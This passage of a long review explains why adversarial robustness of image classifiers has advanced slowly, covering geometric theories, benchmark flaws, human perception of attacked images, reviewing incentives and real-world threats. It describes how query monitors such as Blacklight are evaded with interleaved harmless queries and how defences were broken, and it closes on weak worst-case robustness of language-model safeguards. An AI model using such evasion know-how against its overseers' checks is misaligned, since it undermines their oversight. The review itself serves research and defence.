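$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2 ,$$

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. For two random points in the cube, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width therefore each contribute 1/6. In the other d directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With D = 3,072 and radii chosen to match an ordinary network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

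The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that are further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from the RobustBench list, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. The networks showed this pattern even though no one had trained them to reduce the dimension.

### Is high dimension the cause?

A correlation and a toy model aren't enough to show that high dimension causes adversarial examples, and the measurements have several problems. The first is that the ratio of 3,060 may mostly describe the starting noise. A million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about

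$$\frac{3072}{1 + 3072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}063 .$$

A tiny change to the noise is enough to make an ordinary network confidently classify it as a cat, so the samples stay close to where they started. A robust network requires a longer search, which moves the samples further and makes them more alike. The dimension and the distance would then both reflect how far the search had to go, so their agreement would not be independent support for the theory.

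Dimension in the strict sense doesn't distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones either. If a network gives an image 91% confidence, it also gives more than 90% to every image close enough to it, so each manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions. The manifolds differ in size and shape, and even a tiny set can have full dimension.

The confidence threshold also favours robust networks. They typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks, which may be part of the reason their accepted images vary less.

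Finally, the distances are too large to explain successful attacks within the standard L∞ budget, which allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. A squared distance of 50 in the toy model is an L2 distance of about 7, four times that limit. For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the measured squared distance was about 600, an L2 distance of about 24. Yet attacks within the budget still fool such networks on about a fifth of the images they otherwise classify correctly. An attacker only has to move an image across the nearest class boundary, which can be much closer than any region of 90% confidence.

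An experiment could test whether low dimension causes robustness better than further correlations could. Researchers could train a network to reject noise and other unnatural images, without adversarial training, and check whether attacks on photographs become harder. If attacks did not become harder, low dimension would be a result of robustness rather than a cause.

### The dimpled manifold

In 2021, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a different geometric picture, the dimpled manifold model. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional sheet within the space of all possible images. According to the model, training first pulls the boundary between classes close to this sheet, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. An image then crosses the boundary if it moves a short distance off the sheet, in a direction in which natural images hardly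 vary. This would explain why adversarial changes are small and look like noise. On this view, adversarial training mainly makes the dimples deeper.

The model fits much of the other evidence, including the large set of unnatural images that networks accept. But Salvatore and colleagues cite work by Stutz and colleagues that also found adversarial examples on the sheet of natural images, so moving off the sheet can't be the whole explanation. The model also treats attack directions as mostly meaningless, while Ilyas and colleagues' next-class experiment suggests that many contain real information about the target class.

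### What each explanation implies for defences

Most of these accounts describe different stages of the same process. Photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the class, ordinary training rewards networks for learning them, and superposition may let an attacker trigger the network's response to them through unrelated features. Near any one image, the effects of small pixel changes add up almost linearly. The accounts differ more in the remedies they suggest.

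| Explanation | Implied remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Make networks less linear | Such networks have mostly hidden their gradients |
| Non-robust features | Adversarial training, or training images without fragile features | Both work in part, but lower clean accuracy |
| Overfitting and wrong labels | Cleaner labels, more images, earlier stopping | All the fragility disappears in Nakkiran's toy dataset, but not on photographs |
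| Superposition | Store fewer features, or give them more room | Direct tests only in toy models |
| Large perceptual manifolds | Train networks to be confident only on natural-looking images | A correlation across existing networks |
| Dimpled manifold | Push the boundary further from the images in unnatural directions | Adversarial training may already do this |

The explanation based on non-robust features has the best experimental support, since it correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the training data of real networks. It also makes slow progress less surprising, because a defence has to stop a network from using information that would raise its score on clean test images, and then get it to learn enough robust features to replace that information. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need more examples, which fits this explanation because discarding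 features leaves less usable information in each image.

If superposition makes networks fragile, a robust network would have to store fewer features or keep them further apart, so it would also need more capacity to reach the same accuracy. Adversarial training does need larger networks than ordinary training, but other explanations predict this too. A better test would be to change how much the features in a real image classifier overlap without changing the features, which interpretability tools can't yet do.

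## Does the benchmark ask for the right thing?

The explanations so far assume that a network should give the same answer for every image within the perturbation budget. This is right only if no permitted change alters what the picture shows. Benchmarks substitute a limit on brightness changes for that condition because a computer can check the limit, but the two don't always match. Brightening a whole photograph by 9 levels exceeds the L∞ limit of 8 but doesn't change what the picture shows. A change can also stay within a limit and replace one object with another.

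Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, illustrated the second problem by replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had an L2 norm of 19, and random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. If 𝒪(x) is the label people would give to image x, the norm test assumes that

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \leq \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x).$$

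For an image x, ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that turns it into a picture of another class. If the budget is below ε*(x), no allowed change alters the correct label, but a network that passes the test may still fail on larger changes that also leave the label the same. If the budget is above ε*(x), the test can penalise a network for giving the label a person would give. No single budget suits every image, because ε*(x) is much lower for a small object that is easy to cover than for one that fills the frame.

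A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding an ideal one is as hard as classification. An ideal measure would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a measure, a classifier could label every image correctly from one labelled example per class, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

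There is evidence that, on CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and that 32/255, a budget some defences have aimed for, is enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another. The standard budget of 8/255 is much smaller but is still large enough to change what some images show.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their record-holding network misclassified. Three of the researchers labelled every image and rated their confidence as low or high, and later did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, was the fourth rater for the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were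 invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack seemed to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to the original photographs. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicted. The next table shows how removing the invalid images affects the scores.

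| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures, so comparing its score with 100% overstates how much it could improve. But removing these images raises the estimated human score as much as the network's, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The network still fails on 1,902 images, most of which people can recognise.

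All of these figures are rough. The three raters belonged to the team whose network was being assessed, and a larger group of outsiders might disagree with them. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% doesn't measure people's robust accuracy. An attack designed to fool people would presumably produce a lower figure.

The filtered score of 79.49% is probably too high, because the raters checked only the images the network got wrong. The attack may also have changed what some of the other 7,371 images show, in which case the network got credit for keeping a label that no longer fits. Some of the 727 images may have been unclear even before the attack. Of the 2,629 images the network got wrong, it mislabelled 632 without any attack, and the rule for validity ignored how people had rated the clean versions.

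Invalid images may affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training. They did not measure how often this happens, but if it is common, adversarial training teaches networks some wrong labels.

### How easily attacks fool people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers built the attacks on ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the human eye's blurring, and used a budget of 32/255. As a control, they turned each attack's change upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes nearly all its effect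 on networks.

In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, people made more mistakes with the attacked pictures than with the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the attack did more than make the pictures harder to see. With unlimited time, though, the attacks generally didn't change people's answers.

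Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. They chose the attack's target 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 levels, people chose the target 52% of the time, while a network that the attack hadn't been built on chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to label a single picture instead, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

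In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect by building their attacks on adversarially trained networks. They showed ImageNet pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size built on an ordinary network barely affected people. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

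An L2 budget of 30 is large. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, it changes each value by about 20 levels, and it is ten times the budget used to train the network. The change also had to be about twice as large for people to be disrupted as much as a separately trained robust network. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of attack helps explain Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. An attack on an ordinary network can use patterns that people hardly notice, but an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people use too. Invalid images will therefore probably become more common as networks improve.

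Other researchers doubt that people and networks see adversarial images alike. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between the two was weak, varied widely across people and images, and fell to near chance in controlled experiments. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. These findings fit Gaziv and colleagues' result for ordinary networks, but they don't explain why attacks on robust networks affected people so strongly.

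### Networks that ignore real changes

Tramèr and colleagues also studied the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the picture changes class but the network keeps its old answer. They attacked handwritten digits from MNIST as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate and shift the training digits of other classes slightly, and find the one closest to the 8, such as a 3.
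3. Alter the 8 towards that 3, within the budget.
4. Ask people which digit they see.

Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of images. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88% of these succeeded. A budget of 0.4 is very large. It can bring a black pixel and a white one to within 0.2 of each other, and it can turn the two closest MNIST training digits from different classes into the same image.

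Researchers nevertheless claimed that some defences were robust at that budget. One network came with a proof that it classified at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it still gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same even on images where the right answer had changed.

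Adversarial training made this failure worse. Some images of digits were changed by 0.3 so that people saw a different digit. An undefended ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of these images, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none. Even networks trained with perturbation budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

These networks still score well on MNIST because its digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude cues are enough. For instance, the number of bright pixels is fairly good evidence that an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4. The test set contains no images that would expose this shortcut. Rotating and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

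Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem on harder datasets once networks became robust enough. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 may now be close to that point. If attacks on other networks also make about 7% of the test images invalid, a network can score above 93% only by giving some altered images their original labels when people no longer would.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

A network can also pass the standard test but fail badly against an attacker with a different limit. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested large CIFAR-10 networks under three norms. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and their L1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white. The last column gives the share of images classified correctly under all three kinds of attack.

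| Training of WideResNet-70-16 | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L2 attacks | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| L∞ attacks, then briefly L∞ and L1 | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |

Training on L∞ attacks gave good protection against L2 attacks but very little against L1 attacks, which concentrate the change in a few pixels. Three more passes through the training data, using both L∞ and L1 attacks, raised accuracy under all three attacks from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks alone by 11 points. The more broadly robust network would therefore rank far lower on the standard leaderboard.

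The extra training didn't need L2 attacks, for a geometric reason. If a linear classifier withstands two changes to an image, it also withstands any weighted average of them. Averages of the permitted L∞ and L1 changes include every L2 change up to about

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{8}{255}} \approx 0.61,$$

which is more than the L2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but the prediction held in Croce and Hein's experiments.

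*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had already shown how to train one network against the worst of the three kinds of change. At each step of the attack, its method computes a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. In Croce and Hein's tests on a small network trained from scratch, this method gave 43.9% accuracy under all three attacks, compared with 6.3% for L∞ training alone, but took about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein's own method reached 42.4% without the extra computation.

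Real attackers don't have to respect any norm, so researchers have also tested networks on changes they weren't trained to resist. Croce and Hein tried eight, including stickers covering part of the image, artificial fog and snow, and stretching. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on L∞ attacks correctly classified only 2.0% of images under all eight. Training on L∞ and L1 attacks raised this to 15.9%.

Optimising harder for one norm can reduce robustness to other changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six kinds of attack not used in training, including fog, snow and distortions of the compressed JPEG file. On each attack, a score of 100 means that a network does as well as networks trained against that attack.

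| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a moderate perturbation budget tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the L∞ score by 16 points but lowered the score on unseen attacks by more than 10. A leaderboard that measures only L∞ robustness would count the larger budget as an improvement.

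### Proposed replacements

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test set. This corrects the most obvious errors, but people have to look at the images, and the attack produces different images for each network. A fixed list based on one network may therefore remove images that are still clear when another network is attacked. Checking each new entry's images by hand would make the test more accurate, but slower and more subjective.

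Another proposal is to test each network against many kinds of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. A network's score for each attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, so even the network with that score was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The worst-case score is a harsh standard, because a single very strong attack can determine it.

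Some of the usual ways to raise L∞ robustness did not help in this wider test. A million synthetic images improved the average score but had little effect on the worst-case score. In Dai and colleagues' main comparison, smaller ResNets generally did better than larger ones, probably because the larger ones fitted the attacks used in training too closely. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score.

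A third proposal replaces the worst case with a probability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of a network f at an image x with correct label y as

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where δ is a random change within a chosen limit. A network that gives the right answer for 99.9% of random changes scores 0.999, even if an attacker could easily find one of the others. This is a sensible measure for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, where engineers may only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

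However, high probabilistic robustness is little evidence that a classifier can withstand deliberate attacks. In the earlier example of a linear classifier for cats and dogs, an image with a score of −0.5 is 29 standard deviations from changing class under random changes of 8 levels. Its probabilistic robustness is therefore almost exactly 1, even though an attacker can easily change its class.

PRBench compares 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness, and in most cases it did better on both than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Those methods kept higher clean accuracy but gave up worst-case robustness. Switching the benchmark to probabilistic robustness would therefore favour adversarial training less, mainly because the networks would lose less clean accuracy. But it would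 also stop measuring the problem that made adversarial examples interesting.

### The case for keeping the norm test

The norm test's main advantage is precision. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within 8/255 of the original and whether the network mislabels it, without asking people what they see. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around well-defined L∞ and L2 tasks for this reason, and with fixed rules researchers can compare a network from 2017 with one from 2024. A test based on human judgement would need new raters for each attack, and the score could change because the raters changed.

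Any broader kind of robustness also requires resistance to small changes that wouldn't alter the label people give an image. If a network labels the original and changed images differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Passing the norm test doesn't make a network safe from stickers or fog, but training for the test helps somewhat against other attacks. In Croce and Hein's experiments, L∞ training raised average accuracy on the eight unfamiliar attacks from 12.2% to 30.5%.

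Tramèr and colleagues' results are the best argument against relying on the norm test alone, since training with even a small perturbation budget made MNIST networks more likely to ignore real changes to the digit. A sensible compromise is to keep the norm test at a modest budget and add tests for other attacks and for excessive invariance. At today's scores, the norm test still finds many real failures on CIFAR-10, because people can still recognise most of the attacked images that the best network misclassifies. It will become less informative as scores approach 90%, when a larger share of the remaining failures may be images that people can't label correctly either.

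## Have research habits and incentives slowed progress?

Some of the harshest explanations for the slow progress come from researchers who blame their own field. Progress has been slow despite a large and growing number of papers. Carlini, who kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, reported more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018) and over 9,000 by 2024 in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of it. In roughly the same period, the best listed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 60% to 74%.

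The count overstates how much work went into raising that score, because the list is unfiltered and includes papers on attacks as well as defences. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 category has 98 robust networks, less than 1% of the number of papers on the list.

### How weak tests pass review

After helping to break thirteen published defences, Carlini (2020) explained in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* why conferences kept accepting papers on defences that could be broken. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers at a time, and too few reviewers knew how to test a defence, so some unsound papers got in by luck. Authors also had little reason to attack their own work seriously, because if they broke a defence they had spent six months building, they had nothing to publish. Carlini says that good attacks take time and that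 nobody required them, but doesn't accuse authors of testing badly on purpose.

Researchers who checked other people's defences could also get little credit for it. In the 2021 slides *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini quotes a reviewer who faulted the paper on the thirteen defences because its attacks used existing techniques. One of the paper's main findings was that those techniques still worked. NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, eventually published it.

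Reviewers later missed a serious flaw in SABRE, a defence that filters an image before a network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the SABRE paper in 2024. The paper claimed that the defence cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of the published code, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

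The paper's results contained warning signs that its evaluation was flawed. It reported 92.66% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under the PGD attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Carlini showed GPT-4 parts of the paper along with a 2019 checklist for testing defences, and GPT-4's answers identified both problems.

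SABRE's designers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean the most effective of several standard attacks, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. They also objected to using a language model to judge research. They then released three revised versions of the code, and each time Carlini reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 4% or less with only a tiny change. SABRE was the second defence in two years that the conference had accepted despite an obviously flawed evaluation. Carlini suggests that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a claim of a small improvement.

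In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a set of slides from 2022, Carlini argues that difficulty alone can't excuse this record. Cryptography is difficult too, but cryptographers arrived at AES, an encryption standard he calls "basically perfect", in less than six years. The comparison is fair as a criticism of testing standards but less fair as a measure of progress, because the designers of a cipher can choose any function that scrambles a message well, while a classifier has to agree with people about what photographs show.

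Poor testing wasted effort, but the timing suggests it wasn't the main obstacle. AutoAttack and RobustBench appeared in 2020 and made false claims much easier to catch. If unreliable results had been holding the field back, robust accuracy should have risen faster after that. Instead, the pace fell from six or seven points a year to about two. In the 2024 talk, Carlini recalled being optimistic in 2020, when the trend pointed to around 90% accuracy by 2024. However, the easiest gains may have run out around 2020, which could have hidden any benefit from better testing.

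### Reviewers who ask too much

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue that reviewers have seen so many defences broken that they distrust new ones and expect them to be nearly perfect, while holding attack papers to much looser standards. They found that two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks (attacks on a finished model's inputs) in 2023, and only 4 on defences against them.

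They describe two defence papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called the method "merely a clever version of gradient masking" without proposing an attack that would break it. A reviewer of the other asked for adaptive attacks that the authors had already run. The authors asked how to design better attacks and got no answer.

Eykholt and colleagues' example of a lenient standard for attacks is a 2023 paper on fooling software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, would have to know the inner workings of the detection model. They estimate that the attacker would also need to know roughly 25,000 of a week's record accesses, while a doctor working all seven days would see about 140.

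Eykholt and colleagues trace both problems to the habit of studying a model in isolation. A real attacker usually has to probe a system before fooling it, and the system's owner can watch for this, limit queries or block the account. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight, a detector that flags an incoming image if it closely resembles one of the last 50. Without Blacklight, both attacks in the table eventually succeeded in all 100 trials.

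| Network | Attack | Successes in 100 trials with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | PGD | 41 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 24 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD | 7 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 13 |

Monitoring worked better with a robust network because the attacker had to send more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch the attack. The detector raised no false alarms on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or on 117,577 photographs of landmarks. But PGD's successes against the robust network rose from 7 to 25 when the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless images between attempts.

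Monitoring also can't stop an attacker who has a copy of the network, builds the adversarial example offline and sends only the finished image. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use harmless queries to train such a copy. Their proposal is sensible for companies that run an online service, but it wouldn't raise robust accuracy under white-box attacks.

The evidence cited to show that defence research has stalled is thin. It covers one year at two security conferences and leaves out machine-learning conferences, which receive many defence papers. Carlini complained that good papers on defences against more limited attackers never got accepted. Complaints that reviewers are too lenient and that they are too strict could both be right, because a reviewer who can't check a claim may accept a flawed paper that makes bold claims and reject a sound one. Nobody in this debate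 has measured how often reviewers make either mistake.

### Did anyone need the defences?

Companies might have put more money into robust classifiers if attackers had been using small pixel changes against them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at more than fifty defence papers. Nearly all assumed that the attacker was given a random image and could change it only by a limited amount. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes no one could notice, and found no compelling example.

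Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers won't mind. A saboteur who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. If a classifier already makes mistakes on ordinary images, an attacker may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and tested them on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was very robust within its L∞ budget. Half the time, they needed six tries or fewer to find a mistake.

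Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. Errors from small changes matter for security, in Goodfellow's view, because attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. The choice between an ordinary and a robust network should therefore depend on how often attackers are likely to appear. The CIFAR-10 scores allow a rough calculation. If an ordinary network is right on a share *a* of clean images and on no attacked ones, a robust network with clean accuracy *c* and robust accuracy *r* does better overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

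$$q = \frac{a - c}{(a - c) + r}.$$

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network was a better choice than the undefended WideResNet on RobustBench only if at least 15% of images were under attack. For Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, the threshold is 1.5%, or about 7% against the best ordinary classifier. These figures assume that all mistakes are equally harmful and that attackers stay within the L∞ budget. Even so, few companies in 2017 would have expected attacks on 15% of their images, so most had good reason not to use the defence.

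Practitioners have mostly taken the same view. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, report that practitioners aren't very concerned about these attacks and don't want to give up accuracy to resist them. One respondent to an earlier industry survey they cite said the subject "looks futuristic". Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that small-norm attacks were not a significant concern for those systems and that the published defences had done little for security in practice.

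In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. They found that all six attack types they asked about, including adversarial examples, could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had too much access. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all, and researchers studying black-box attacks assumed more queries than was realistic. The participants came from social media, online communities and personal contacts, so they may not be typical of the industry.

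Evidence about actual attackers is scarcer. According to Eykholt and colleagues, *Real attackers don't compute gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023) examined a working detector of phishing websites and found few adversarial inputs. None came from a published attack. The scammers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network traffic, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients to evade detection.

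Criminals fool image classifiers when it is profitable. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters in China who fooled a face recognition system without needing gradients. In 2018, they used a deepfake app to turn high-quality photographs into moving faces. They fed these directly into the system through a phone modified to bypass its camera, and issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

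Successful gradient attacks may leave no trace, so some may have gone unnoticed. The threat may also be growing, because some developers now build products around image encoders with public weights, such as CLIP, which gives attackers much of the access that used to be rare. But for most of the time since 2013, companies had little visible reason to pay for robustness to small pixel changes.

### Attacks on vehicles and robots

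The best evidence that robust vision matters comes from physical attacks. Evtimov and colleagues cite researchers who fooled face recognition with specially designed glasses frames, road-sign classifiers with stickers, and laser-based depth sensing with manufactured objects. Another team made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road.

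Such attacks still work in 2026. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The stereo cameras of an autonomous vehicle behind it, which judge distance by comparing two views, then underestimated the distance to part of the patterned vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. Drones and ground robots could make the same mistake, and ordinary repeated patterns such as fence stripes can cause it without an attacker.

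These demonstrations are a strong reason to make vision systems safer, but not to pursue a higher score on CIFAR-10. Stickers and projected patterns change some pixels by more than 8/255, and L∞ training helps only somewhat against other kinds of change. Rampazzi's team found the same weakness in conventional depth algorithms and AI models, and designed fixes for how each handles repeated patterns. Physical attacks can also be unreliable. Evtimov and colleagues found that a network's answer could be close to the attacker's target in one video frame and far from it in another.

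### The move to language models

Many of the field's researchers now work on language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the history of image classifiers as a warning for that work. The image problem had a clear goal, limit on the attacker and measure of success. Gradient attacks found worst cases better than people could, and some defences came with proofs. Yet after a decade the problem remains largely unsolved, and many tests of defences still lack rigour. Language models offer none of these advantages, so Rando and colleagues expect progress to be even harder to achieve and measure.

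Rando and colleagues respond to several more hopeful views, including the view that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and the field looks less successful now only because it has moved on to real threats. They agree that attacks on real systems are worth studying, but argue that precise problems let researchers compare methods and build on earlier results. They see little hope of the field solving vaguer problems if it can't solve precise ones.

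Some researchers think language models may be easier to protect than image classifiers. "Guacamole" is the right answer for some pictures and wrong for a picture of a cat, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. Some therefore hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal signals. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until attackers adapted to them.

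Others say that layers of safeguards may be enough, or that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that typical failures may have become rarer, but see barely any improvement in the worst case. Complicated, secret safeguards are also harder to test properly. In the 2024 talk, Carlini said that two days were enough to tell whether an image defence worked, but that probably nobody could do the same for a language model.

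The move to language models may help explain why RobustBench lists no CIFAR-10 networks published after 2024, but it can't explain why progress slowed after October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT.

### What better incentives could have changed

Poor incentives explain why unsound defences got published, but not why the defences didn't work. Most designers of the thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 had tried to break their own work with adaptive attacks. Stricter reviewers would have rejected the papers, but that wouldn't have made the networks more robust. Researchers always had a strong incentive to find a defence that worked, because it would have survived those attacks and made them famous. Better incentives might have led more people to try other approaches, but nobody can say what they would have found.

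Lack of investment is a more convincing explanation for slow progress on ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose sharply once researchers used standard training techniques and then far more data and computation.

More money would probably have helped less on CIFAR-10. The largest language models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, at least 7,000 times as many as the network with the highest listed score. Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast implies an average gain of 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, using as much compute as the largest language models would add about 7 points, or somewhat more because the earlier increases help most, and the network would still fail on nearly one attacked image in five.
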